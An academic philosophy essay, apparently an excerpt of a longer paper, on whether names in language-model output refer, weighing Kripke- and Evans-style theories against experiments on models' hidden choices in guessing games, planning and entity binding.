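This objection applies to every inscription, including the name "Shakespeare" in a printed biography, so it is not specific to language models. It also leaves unexplained how generated text is connected to its subject. Baggio and Murphy suggest that a model's output can be *about* electrons without referring to them, because it has the subject matter the same claims would have if people had made them. By that test the ants' path is about Peano, since a person who wrote those words would have been writing about him. To exclude the ants, Baggio and Murphy would have to appeal to how the marks were produced, most obviously to the history of the words.

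They are more persuasive about the third premise. Codsworth, a robot in the *Fallout* games, speaks in a voice taken from recordings of a man long dead, which gives the illusion that it belongs to a linguistic community. They argue that language models would likewise be very unusual members of such a community, because the models have no intentions and cannot locate themselves in physical or social space. If anything qualifies as a member, it may be the characters that a model simulates in conversation.

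But a name can perhaps keep its reference when it passes through something that is not a member of any community. Most parties to the dispute agree that "Shakespeare" on a photocopy still refers to the poet, although a photocopier is not a member of one. If names can keep their reference in this way, Mandelkern and Linzen don't need to claim that language models are members. They need to identify some feature of the models that preserves reference as copying does, even though a model writes new sentences.

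### Training as a substitute for an intention

Koch looks for this feature in how developers build models. He assumes that language models have no mental states, so bibliotechnists can use his argument if it succeeds. The argument concerns only whether the names in generated text refer, not whether the model itself refers to anyone.

He first argues that Kripke's theory requires, at most, that Martha intend to use "Obama" for whoever other people use it for. It can't require her to intend to refer to a particular person she can identify, because the point of the theory was that she doesn't need to know who Obama is. She also doesn't need to form the intention to follow other people's use every time she says the name, since people use names more or less automatically. Once she has learned the name, it is enough that she doesn't decide to use it differently.

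Koch agrees that learning a name, and so joining the chain, takes more than starting to produce a name that others have used. Something must ensure that the new user's later uses continue the earlier ones. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that design does it in language models, because developers build them to use words as the training text uses them. His argument has three premises: (1) the names in the training text refer; (2) a new user preserves their reference if something ensures continuity with earlier use and nothing redirects the name; (3) training ensures continuity, and a model without intentions cannot decide to redirect a name. Koch adds that the third premise is true of current models only because of how people build them, since a developer could train a system to depart from human usage.

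The second premise is the controversial one, because it replaces Kripke's intention with anything that serves the same purpose. Koch defends it by arguing that Kripke wanted to exclude cases like the aardvark, in which someone takes a name out of its chain and uses it for something else. If that was the condition's only purpose, a system that cannot repurpose a name in this way does not need the intention. This reading is reasonable, but anyone who thinks referring is essentially something people do on purpose will not accept it. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's uses of names are connected to human chains of communication at all, but argues that its output can still have meaning and be true or false.

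Koch tries to show that his result does not depend on the details of Kripke's theory. Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the main causal source of the information that people associate with it. Evans was thinking of beliefs and similar states, but Koch proposes that statistics about the words surrounding a name could play the same role in a language model. These statistics come from human texts, so the information would have the same source as it did for the people who wrote them. Koch calls this a rough sketch, and it shows that Evans's theory can be adapted to language models without settling whether that adaptation is right.

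Green (2025) replied in the same journal, *Philosophy of AI*, with *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*. He objects to Koch's statement that developers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the training text. Models represent words as lists of numbers derived from statistics, which is not how people appear to learn words. A model that only processes text also cannot look at a beach ball and call it red, or apologise to someone, as a person can.

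Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he was describing what developers build models to do, not how models do it. Martha cannot perceive Obama either, and a person who was unable to apologise could still use names. This seems to answer the objection, because Koch needs the model to keep using "Peano" for Peano, and it need not resemble people in other respects to do that.

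Koch's answer doesn't address another of Green's points. Koch considers explicit intentions and the absence of a contrary intention, but most intentions are implicit, like those that guide us when we walk or eat. If someone who had been talking about Obama told us that she had no intention at all of referring to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had referred to him. Green concludes that a speaker needs an intention, perhaps an implicit one, whenever she uses the name. This weakens Koch's account of later uses, at least for people. Something other than an intention might still secure reference in a language model, so Koch's second premise remains a plausible but unproven extension of Kripke's theory.

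### Words used as words of a language

Green thinks there is an easier way to show that generated names refer. He uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as words of a language. Green could utter "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means. If he treated the first word as a noun and the second as a verb, he would be performing a phatic act, and "Mbwa" would refer to dogs even though he didn't know it. Dust that settled on the floor in the shape of the same letters would contain no words, because grammar would not have influenced where the dust fell.

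The argument has three premises. (1) Producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar is a phatic act. (2) Words in a phatic act have their usual meaning. (3) Language models are sensitive to grammar. So names in a model's output refer to what they usually refer to. Unlike Koch's argument, this one covers words such as "every" and "not", which do not seem to stand for anything that someone could have named.

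Koch attacks the first premise and does not dispute the third. Austin required a speaker to utter words *as* belonging to a language, and Koch takes this to mean that she must intend them to belong to it. An English speaker who coughs and happens to make a noise exactly like "go" has not performed a phatic act. In an example from John Searle, an American soldier captured by Italian troops tries to pass as a German by reciting a line of German he doesn't understand. According to Koch, the soldier performs a phatic act only if he intends the sounds to count as a German sentence. Koch concludes that models cannot perform phatic acts because they have no intentions.

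It is odd for Koch to rely on this objection, because he has argued that a model's design can replace the intention in Kripke's theory. Green could say the same about the intention in Austin's. Unlike a cough that happens to sound like English, a model produces English because developers trained it on English. Koch would have to explain why design can replace an intention in his own argument but not in Green's.

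His objection to the second premise is better. Suppose a competent English speaker makes up a name at random, "Buguhajorishka", and it happens to be the name of someone she has never heard of and has no connection to. She has not referred to that person. We can tell from the grammar that the word is a name, but not whose name it is. Green could answer that "Buguhajorishka", unlike "Peano", has no usual reference in English. But the natural explanation of why "Peano" has its usual reference is that people have used it for Peano. Green's argument may show that models produce real English words, but to explain why one of those words refers to Peano, he needs a chain of uses or something very like it.

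Green rightly raises a complication that also affects Koch. A training text may use "Aristotle" both for the ancient philosopher and for the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. Both chains lead to the same model, and on Koch's assumptions the model has no intention that could select one of them. Green suggests that the name is then ambiguous in the output. A sentence about the doctrine of the four causes will concern the philosopher and one that mentions Jackie Onassis will concern the magnate, but in some cases there may be no fact about which man the name refers to. Bibliotechnists can accept this because most familiar names still keep their reference.

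### Where the chain runs out

None of these arguments extends to a name that a model has just coined. Mandelkern and Linzen need people to have already used the name for its bearer, Koch needs earlier uses for the model to continue, and Green needs the word to have a usual meaning. Even Kripke's condition, which Ostertag insists on, requires a speaker to preserve a reference that someone else gave the name. If no one had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre before GPT-4 produced it, GPT-4 had no existing reference to preserve.

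GPT-4 had a causal connection to Robespierre, unlike the speaker who made up "Buguhajorishka", who had none to the person with that name. Its training text presumably contained a great deal about Robespierre, and what it wrote about "Marion Starlight" depended on that material. But the connection ran through written uses of Robespierre's own names, which does not by itself make a different name refer to him.

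Koch briefly considers how a model might introduce a name. It cannot name something by pointing at it, but it could in principle give a description and let users adopt the name for whatever fits. He finds it plausible that this would add a new name to the language, but considers familiar names more important and returns to them. His substitute for an intention does not explain how a model could introduce a name. Training can make a model continue an existing practice, but someone who introduces a name by description has to decide that the name will stand for whatever fits. Koch does not say what would replace that decision in a system without intentions.

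## New names for old and new things: the cases and what models do in them

Lederman and Mahowald's challenge to bibliotechnism rests on two examples of new names. In one, a model gives a new name to a dead revolutionary, and in the other it names the parts of a picture it has just drawn. The first example is less straightforward than it looks, because it is unclear when, if ever, the model settles whom the name refers to.

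### What counts as novel reference

An inscription of a name in a model's output is a case of novel reference if and only if (a) it refers to a particular thing and (b) no inscription of that name in the source text refers to that thing. The source text has to include the prompt. Otherwise, "Bramblewick" in the poem about the tortoise would count as novel reference.

The pairing of the name with the thing has to be new, but the name and the thing do not. Lederman and Mahowald's preprint uses the phrase "novel names to refer to novel entities", and the published abstract is worded similarly, but that description fits only the second of their examples.

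Someone with access to the whole source text could search it to check condition (b), but no search could establish condition (a), which is the point in dispute.

A sentence can be new without containing novel reference. "Plato was born in 1564" may be a new sentence, but "Plato" still refers to the man it has always referred to. Novel reference also differs from the misuse of an old name. Suppose a model writes that Danton died on the guillotine the day after his arrest in Thermidor. This is true of Robespierre, but the sentence is a false statement about Danton, because the name's history connects it to him and nothing in the text assigns the name to anyone else. If the model had first said that it would call Robespierre "Danton" for the rest of the conversation, the same sentence could be true and a case of novel reference.

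Fiction is harder to separate. Asked for a story, a model may invent a lighthouse keeper called Elspeth Quill. Some philosophers hold that such a name refers to nothing, and others that it refers to a fictional character, an abstract object that storytelling creates. Lederman and Mahowald avoid this dispute by asking for true facts about a real person. But some novels portray real people under invented names. Readers of *Primary Colors* (1996) recognised Bill Clinton in its hero, Jack Stanton, but "Jack Stanton" doesn't seem to be a name for Clinton. If Stanton does something in the novel that Clinton never did, that isn't a false claim about Clinton. Readers can therefore identify the person behind a name even when the name does not refer to that person. If readers think of Robespierre when they read about Marion Starlight, that is some evidence that the name refers to him, but it isn't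 enough on its own.

### The two examples

The prompt for the first example, which Lederman and Mahowald print in an appendix, sets up a game in which the user tries to guess a person's identity. The made-up name must be unrelated to the person's real one, and the model must never say who the person is.

GPT-4 wrote that Marion Starlight was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, played a critical role in the Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald say that the name "plausibly" refers to Robespierre. They count the task as a success only if the training text contains no earlier uses of the name, but they could not check this because GPT-4's training text is unpublished.

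In the second task, a model has to draw an ASCII picture (one made of keyboard characters) that it has never seen before, name elements of the picture, and then describe it using those names. The paper includes no transcript for this task, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that it is well within the abilities of current models. They cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 drew pictures in code and then identified and changed their parts, and a 2022 study of how models handle unfamiliar arrangements of directions and colours.

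That is a reasonable expectation, but the model's success is assumed, and it could fail in ways that matter. Suppose a model draws two towers joined by a bridge, and names the left tower Ombrel and the bridge Tasket. It has to keep the names apart, and its later descriptions have to match the drawing. A model processes the text picture as one long sequence of tokens, so it has to work out which characters stand above which others. If it wrote that Ombrel was the taller tower when both were the same height, or named a third tower that it had not drawn, readers would have reason to doubt that the names referred to anything. Such errors are easy to find by comparing the description with the picture.

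Lederman and Mahowald consider the second example stronger because the named object did not exist in that form until the model created it. Robespierre already has names in the training text, and a bibliotechnist might hope to explain a new name for him through the old ones. Nobody had named the left tower in that picture, so a bibliotechnist can't explain "Ombrel" through an older name, but can still try to explain it through the words that describe the tower, since "left" and "tower" are in the training text.

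The second example has another advantage, which Lederman and Mahowald do not mention. The picture, the names and the sentences that connect them are all in the conversation, so the reference of "Ombrel" does not depend on a hidden choice by the model, whereas the reference of "Marion Starlight" may well depend on one.

### Whose life GPT-4 described

Robespierre, Louis Antoine de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon all sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died on the guillotine on 28 July 1794. Most readers will think of Robespierre, who joined the Committee in July 1793 and was arrested the day before he died.

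The pamphlet doesn't clearly fit any of the three. Robespierre and Saint-Just were famous mainly for their speeches, although some of these circulated in print. The best-known pamphlet of the Revolution is *What Is the Third Estate?* (1789) by Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, but it attacked the privileges of the nobility more than the monarchy, and Sieyès lived until 1836. Camille Desmoulins fits this clue better, since he argued for a republic in *La France libre* the same year. But he never sat on the Committee, and he died in April 1794, months before Thermidor.

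If "Marion Starlight" refers to whoever fits every clue, it may refer to nobody. If it refers to whoever fits most of them, it probably refers to Robespierre, but only because the clues about paranoia and a critical role suit his reputation better than Saint-Just's or Couthon's. Following Evans's theory of names, one could also ask which person was the main source of the information. Texts about Robespierre presumably contributed most of it, though the detail about the pamphlet may have come from texts about somebody else.

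The simplest answer would be that GPT-4 had picked Robespierre and then made a mistake about him, as people often do. A history teacher might set her class the same riddle, wrongly believing that Robespierre wrote a famous pamphlet against the monarchy. Her invented name would still refer to Robespierre, because she had him in mind when she made it up.

False clues are a greater problem for a new name than for an old one. "Einstein" still refers to Einstein when someone believes he invented the atomic bomb, because the name has a history that leads back to him. "Marion Starlight" has no such history, so only something like the teacher's prior choice of Robespierre can make a false clue a clue about him. It therefore matters whether GPT-4 made such a choice.

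### The hidden choice

Twenty questions is a guessing game with nearly the same structure. One player thinks of an object, and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a chatbot playing the first role generates each answer to be consistent with its earlier ones, rather than choosing an object and sticking to it, and that the set of objects it could still name shrinks as the game goes on.

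Their evidence comes from the end of the game. Suppose the human player gives up and asks for the answer, and the chatbot names an object that fits everything it has said. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. This could not happen if the chatbot had thought of an object at the start and reported it truthfully.

This is because a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so its internal state at any point depends only on the text up to that point. Random sampling can make conversations differ only through the tokens it selects. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines many runs of such a game that are identical up to the request for the answer, with random sampling only in the last reply. If the answers differ, the difference must have arisen in that reply, because every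 run was in the same state before it.

This argument excludes a hidden choice that varies between runs with the same text, but not one that is always the same. Someone who thinks of seven every time has still thought of a number, and perhaps GPT-4 would settle on Robespierre every time it was given this prompt. Resampling from an early enough point can provide evidence about that possibility too.

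Suppose we stop GPT-4's description at four points and, at each one, ask 100 times who Marion Starlight is. The following counts are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Text so far | Robespierre | Saint-Just | Couthon | Sieyès | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the name | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Birth and pamphlet added | 15 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 54 |
| Committee of Public Safety added | 88 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
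| Execution in Thermidor added | 93 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the model had settled on Robespierre before it wrote the name, and answered truthfully, it would have named him 100 times in every row. It named him three times in the first row and 93 in the last. The natural explanation is that each clue narrowed the range of people the model might name, until Robespierre became the likely answer.

The last row is the least informative, because even if it showed 100 answers of "Robespierre", a well-read person who came across the finished description would give the same answer without having chosen anybody beforehand. The first row is the most informative. An experimenter could also skip the question and have the model write the rest of the description 100 times, starting just after the name. If some versions described Mozart, others George Washington and others Robespierre, the name had no settled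 bearer when the model produced it. Lederman and Mahowald do not report a test of this kind, and a single confirmation from GPT-4 that it meant Robespierre would not replace one.

"Marion Starlight" may still refer in the finished text. A person could write a riddle about an invented name by adding clues until they pointed to someone, and the completed riddle could have a definite answer. But we could not explain the writer's first use of the name by saying that she intended it for that person. The same would be true of GPT-4 if its choice of Robespierre emerged from the clues. Defenders of machine intentions could then say that the intention formed gradually, or that only the later inscriptions refer, but not that the model first picked a person and then named him.

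### Tests of hidden choices

Experiments since 2025 have largely supported Shanahan and colleagues. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In separate conversations, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each question. Suppose a model really picks a number x and answers truthfully. The probability that it says yes to the number i is then the probability that it picked i, and these probabilities must add up to one:

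P(yes | 1) + … + P(yes | 10) = P(x = 1) + … + P(x = 10) = 1.

Whether the model picks evenly doesn't affect the score. A model that always picked 7 would answer yes to 7 every time and never to anything else, and would also score 1.

Seven of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, scored 0, meaning they denied having thought of any of the ten numbers. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were estimating whether a guess would be right. Any particular guess is probably wrong, so "no" is always more likely to be correct. When models did say yes, it was mostly to 7, which people also favour.

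A score close to 1 does not prove that the model made a hidden choice either. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, but this seems to have been a coincidence, because it scored 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

Huang and colleagues also ran a version of twenty questions in which up to 250 questions compared the secret object with other objects in size, weight and similar properties. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o completed 13.5 per cent of its games without a contradiction. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stable hidden object. But in a control where they told GPT-4o at every step what the object was, it still completed only 21 per cent of the games without a contradiction, and only 27.5 per cent when they also gave it the correct rankings. Most of the failures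 must therefore have some other cause, such as trouble with the comparisons themselves.

Consistency is an imperfect sign of a hidden choice. In the twenty-questions game of *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), the model picks a word from a fixed set and loses as soon as it contradicts itself. A model could win without ever picking a word, by checking each answer against its earlier ones. This is the behavior Shanahan and colleagues describe.

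A better test asks the model about the same thing in several copies of one conversation. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had models host a game of Hangman, in which the host thinks of a word and shows where each correctly guessed letter belongs. After four turns, they split the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked it to confirm or deny five candidate words, all of which fitted the letters so far and one of which was the word it had revealed. The model passed if it said yes to that word and no to the rest.

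Four open models, working only from the visible conversation, each passed in 2 to 12 per cent of their 50 runs. The smaller GPT-OSS model tended to fail by denying every candidate, while the larger one often failed by saying yes to several words in Hangman. Ready-made memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the conversation, did no better, because the word had never been in the conversation.

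Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that such a model must fail. Suppose the visible pattern is _ _ Z Z, which fits both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses J. The correct answer is yes if the secret is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz". But the visible text is the same in both cases, so the model's probabilities for yes and no don't change, and they can't be right in both.

The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. A model that always chose "jazz" after this text could answer consistently without revealing its word. The proof shows that a hidden choice can't differ between two conversations with the same text, which also follows from Shkolnikov's argument. The low pass rates are needed to show that the tested models did not have a constant hidden choice either.

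The clearest comparison comes from Shkolnikov, an independent researcher. He showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". He then asked which option they had chosen and measured the probability each model gave to each option, rather than sampling answers. The probability was spread across the ten. But the models had no difficulty keeping to a secret choice when the text contained one. When the instructions said the choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability.

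Shkolnikov then let the models reveal a choice at random and added that answer to the conversation. They kept to it in about 99 per cent of branches, and when he asked why they had made the choice, their explanations fitted it. A model that has once said "Robespierre" will therefore probably keep saying it and may explain convincingly why it picked him, but neither is evidence that it had picked him before it was asked.

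### Plans that are not yet in the text

A model's internal state can nevertheless favour a word well before the model writes it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, patterns of internal activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were present, and the line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". The intended ending also shaped the words that led up to it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit", and when they introduced a pattern for "green", it wrote one that ended in "green".

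*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports a related effect in tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. In eight responses that ended in a wrong answer, the model's preference settled on that answer an average of about 19 tokens before the model gave it, so a firm preference can still be mistaken.

These findings are compatible with the failures at Hangman. The state that favours "rabbit" depends on the text so far, and it would be the same in every run with the same first line. But the findings show that a choice can affect what the model writes without appearing in the text so far. When GPT-4 produced "Marion Starlight", its state may already have favoured Robespierre strongly enough to guide the clues. Researchers could look for this in an open model by finding the internal pattern associated with Robespierre just after the invented name, suppressing it, and checking whether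 the model then describes someone else.

If it did, we would have good evidence that the model's description was directed at Robespierre from the start, but this wouldn't settle whether the *name* was directed at him too. The couplet only shows a model planning to use a word that already has a meaning. A model could also plan to write about Robespierre without deciding that "Marion Starlight" will stand for him, just as a novelist can plan a character around a real person without giving that person a new name.

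### When a model writes its choice down

The hidden-choice problem disappears if the choice is available to the model. Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that a chatbot could record the object it has chosen in an internal monologue that the user does not see. Many newer models do something similar. Before they answer, they generate a reasoning trace, which is working text that the user may not see. A trace might contain the sentence "I'll take Robespierre and call him Marion Starlight".

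Recording the choice makes a large difference in the experiments. When Baldelli and colleagues let models keep their traces from turn to turn, pass rates in Hangman rose from 2 to 12 per cent up to 82 to 98 per cent. The gain varied more in a second game, in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness and a medical student asks about symptoms. The four models passed in 16 to 82 per cent of runs with traces, compared with 2 to 26 per cent without them.

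Huang and colleagues found something similar with a magician's routine. The model has to think of four numbers and then duplicate, move and discard them according to instructions. If it does so correctly, the last remaining number equals one it set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, most of the models got this right in fewer than 6 per cent of trials. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145, but o4-mini in only 54.

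Reasoning did not reliably help in the number-guessing test, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.64 and o4-mini 0.03 instead of 1. This is probably because the experiment used a fixed sentence for the reply in which the model claims to have thought of a number. No trace from that moment recorded a number, so the model had no earlier choice to draw on when it reasoned about the later question. A record of the choice helps if the model can still read it, but reasoning that begins only after the question does not supply one.

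A recorded choice also affects what the model writes in the meantime. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret word and had them write a story without revealing it. Most models' stories drifted towards the secret. With "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When told to hide the word actively, the models drifted away from it, which was also detectable. With "patience", Opus 4.6 wrote about smashed crockery and fast driving.

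If "Robespierre" appeared in a trace before the description began, we could therefore expect the name to influence the clues. Mentioning the famous pamphlet would then be a mistake about Robespierre in much the same sense as the history teacher's mistake. This version of the first example is better than the published one, because Lederman and Mahowald describe no such trace for GPT-4. It may also help bibliotechnists, because the "Robespierre" in the trace is a familiar name that can inherit its reference from the training text. They would still have to explain how writing one name next to another can make the second refer to someone if nobody intends it to.

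Baldelli and colleagues point out that standard chat programs discard the trace once the model has replied. If the user asks about Marion Starlight in the next turn, the model has only the visible description to go on and might name Saint-Just. The name can still refer, however. People can go on using a name after everyone has forgotten how it began, and the later inscriptions of "Marion Starlight" would still descend from the first. But the model's later answers are poor evidence of whom it originally picked.

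### Keeping names attached, and sharing them

In the picture example, the model has to remember which name goes with which part. Researchers call this ability binding. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in one country and Bob in another. They found that models attach matching internal signals, which work like tags, to a name and the information that belongs with it. When the researchers altered the tags so that Alice's matched Bob's country, the models answered as if the two people had swapped countries.

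A mechanism like this could explain how a model keeps Ombrel and Tasket apart. It lends some support to the idea that the name is attached to a particular description, and it makes the second example more credible. But the tags connect parts of a text to each other, and would work just as well in a story about two people who never existed. They can't by themselves explain why "Marion Starlight" should stand for a man who died in 1794. They come closer to explaining how the picture gets its name, because the picture is itself part of the text.

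New names also have to spread to become part of a language. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli studied this with a naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They repeatedly paired up language-model agents from a group. Each agent picked a "name" from a short list of letters, and the pair gained points if their picks matched and lost points if they didn't. An agent could see only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group. Even so, the whole group usually came to favour the same letter.

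This shows that models can settle on a common label without a person choosing it. But the letters in this game did not name anything. The agents had no object that a letter could stand for, and they would have scored just as well by agreeing on a colour or a move. A group can therefore stably use the same "name" without the name having a bearer. To be relevant to novel reference, the game would have to include something to talk about, such as an unfamiliar picture, and reward the agents when one could pick out the right part from a name the other had coined.

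## What it takes to introduce a name

Agents in a naming game can agree on a label that refers to nothing, so regular use alone does not make a name refer to something. On the usual view, a name comes to stand for a thing only if someone introduces it intending to use it for that thing. Lederman and Mahowald rely on this premise, which they describe as commonly held. If it is false, bibliotechnists can accept that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre without attributing any attitudes to GPT-4.

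### Pointing and describing

Kripke says in a few lines of *Naming and Necessity* that a name starts with a "baptism", in which someone points at a thing or describes it. *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference* (2025) quotes his example of a person who points to a star and says "that is to be Alpha Centauri", and so commits himself to meaning that star by the name. Kripke's example of naming by description is Neptune. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in Uranus's motion that there must be another planet. If he named it before anyone had seen it, Kripke wrote, he did so by describing it as the planet that caused those irregularities.

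On the pages Lederman and Mahowald cite (96–97), Kripke explicitly requires an intention only of people who receive a name from someone else. Lederman and Mahowald also apply the requirement to the person who introduces the name. This is a natural extension, since anyone who commits to using a name for a certain star has formed an intention. But Kripke does not argue that every name must begin with such a commitment.

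If language models have attitudes, the theory covers them without changes. GPT-4 named Robespierre if it intended to use "Marion Starlight" to refer to him, or to whoever "Robespierre" refers to. In the picture example, the model would have to intend to use a name for part of its drawing. An agent can refer in this sense without language, for instance by pointing, so the theory does not assume that the name already refers.

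Having attitudes of some kind would not be enough to introduce a name, since rabbits may have attitudes and they don't name anything. A model would need an intention about a particular word and a particular man, and the experiments on hidden choices suggest that a model often hasn't settled on anyone unless it has written its choice down. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss the objection that a model cannot intend to refer to bats or briefcases because it has had no contact with them. The usual answer is that deferring to other people's use of a name is enough, and an intention to refer to whoever "Robespierre" refers to would defer in this way.

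Pepp (2016), in *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, separates two claims that bear on what someone needs to introduce a name. The first is that a name refers to a thing because the speaker is thinking of that thing. The second is that thinking of a thing requires some way of working out which thing it is. Philosophers widely agree that Kripke's examples refuted the second claim, but someone can reject it and keep the first. On that view, GPT-4 could name Robespierre while knowing very little about him, as long as it was thinking of him.

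### Names that begin with a description

Evans gave an example in which people introduce a name without thinking of anyone in particular. Suppose we agree to use "Julius" for whoever invented the zip. We may have no idea who that was, but if exactly one person invented it, the name refers to that person. Evans called such names descriptive names. The description determines whom the name refers to, but the two aren't synonyms, because Julius would still have been Julius if he had never invented anything.

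In the example, introducing a name takes two steps. We adopt a rule, and the history of the zip determines which person it selects. Only the first step seems to require attitudes. If a rule for a new name could take effect without anyone adopting it, the name could get a bearer without anyone having intended it for that bearer.

A rule can also select nothing. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed a further planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers called it Vulcan. No such planet existed, so "Vulcan" named nothing. If "Marion Starlight" is a descriptive name for whoever fits all of GPT-4's clues, the clue about the famous pamphlet may mean that it names no one.

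### Names nobody meant to introduce

Evans's best-known objection to Kripke concerns "Madagascar". According to the history he relied on, a form of this name once stood for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and used the name for the island. He intended to use it as the sailors did, so on Kripke's account it should have kept its old reference. But "Madagascar" now refers to the island.

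Nobody decided to give the island a new name, so a name can acquire a bearer without anyone intending to introduce it. But Marco Polo believed that there was a great island called Madagascar, and he and his readers intended to talk about it. Kripke later replied that a present intention to refer to something can override the intention to preserve a name's old reference. The example therefore refutes only the version of the premise that requires somebody to *mean* to give a new name. It does not show that a name can acquire a bearer when nobody has any relevant attitudes.

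Copying errors come closer to producing a name that nobody meant to introduce. By one account, an officer on a British survey ship wrote "? Name" beside an unnamed cape on a chart of Alaska around 1850, and a draughtsman read this as "C. Nome". If so, the man who first wrote "Cape Nome" thought he was copying an existing name. Suppose instead that a scanner had misread the note and a press had printed the chart without anyone checking it. Sailors would have used the chart in the same way, and it seems that "Cape Nome" would still have referred to the cape.

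One explanation is that, by mapmakers' convention, a name printed beside a cape refers to that cape. If so, the name referred to the cape as soon as the press printed it, even though nobody had intended that name for that cape. Another explanation is that the sailors made the name refer to the cape when they started using it.

The second explanation leads to temporal externalism, on which a word's reference at one time depends partly on how people use it later. Lederman and Mahowald mention Henry Jackman's and Jussi Haukioja's work on this theory as a possible start for explaining names without attitudes. They also cite Louis deRosset on names that switch reference and "bad dubbings", and Eliot Michaelson, who argues that some features of an utterance become clear only in retrospect. On Michaelson's view, what Marco Polo's "Madagascar" referred to may have depended on what happened to the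 name afterwards.

If later text can fix what earlier text refers to, the clues that build up after "Marion Starlight" first appears may give every inscription of the name the same bearer, including the first. Historians might also start using the name for Robespierre, and GPT-4's sentences would then turn out to have been about him.

Later clues can only select whoever fits them, so they don't solve the problem of the pamphlet. Later use by historians would settle what the name refers to, but it would bring human intentions back into the explanation. It would also make the name's reference depend on events that seem irrelevant to it. If the historians used "Marion Starlight" for Saint-Just instead, this version would seem to imply that GPT-4 had been writing about Saint-Just all along. And most names that a chatbot invents are never used again after the conversation ends.

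### Joining a practice and founding one

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans explained names through the practices of the communities that use them. Some members of a community are producers, who deal with the name's bearer directly, can recognise it, and add new information to what the community associates with the name. Others are consumers, who rely on that information, as everyone alive today does with the name "Aristotle".

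Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that language models can be consumers too. They have absorbed information associated with many names and can rephrase it and answer questions about it. Evans also required a speaker to show an intention to take part in the practice, but Grindrod omits this requirement. He suggests that the later events Michaelson appeals to could determine which bearer is relevant when several people share a name.

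Grindrod thinks models are only consumers, since they process text and don't deal directly with the things names stand for. A practice needs producers, so it seems to follow that a model could use names but not start a practice of its own. On this view, "Shakespeare" in a model's output refers to the poet, but "Marion Starlight" belongs to no practice that the model could have joined.

Requiring contact with the person named seems too restrictive for descriptive names. Biblical scholars use "Deutero-Isaiah" for the unknown author of later chapters of the Book of Isaiah, though neither they nor the scholar who introduced the name ever met him. A model can't name Robespierre by pointing at him because it has no contact with him, but historians can't point at him any more either, and they could still give him a new name. Something besides contact must distinguish the historian from the model,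 and the obvious candidate is the historian's decision to use the name for him.

The picture example also fits Grindrod's division poorly. A model that has drawn two towers in keyboard characters can go back to the left one, describe it again and correct an earlier mistake about it. To a limited extent, the model is dealing directly with the thing named. If this is enough for Evans's purposes, the model is a producer of information about "Ombrel". Grindrod accepts that the division is inexact, though his examples concern old names. A historian who spread a falsehood about Aristotle could change the practice of using the name without being a producer, and so could an influential model.

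Several accounts that explain old names without appealing to intentions thus explain little about new ones. Grindrod discusses Emma Borg's suggestion that speakers' intentions may be needed to start a linguistic convention, even if they aren't needed to follow it afterwards. On this view, a model can follow the convention for "Shakespeare", but the premise that introducing a name requires intentions is unaffected.

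Jessica Pepp's work leads to a similar difficulty. Her *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) starts from Kripke's and Keith Donnellan's criticisms of description theories. Her talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* uses David Kaplan's distinction between subjectivist and consumerist semantics. In subjectivist semantics, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of the people who produce them. In consumerist semantics, they get it from the language, whatever the user believes or intends. Pepp argues that human language has both kinds of meaning, while a model's output has only the consumerist kind.

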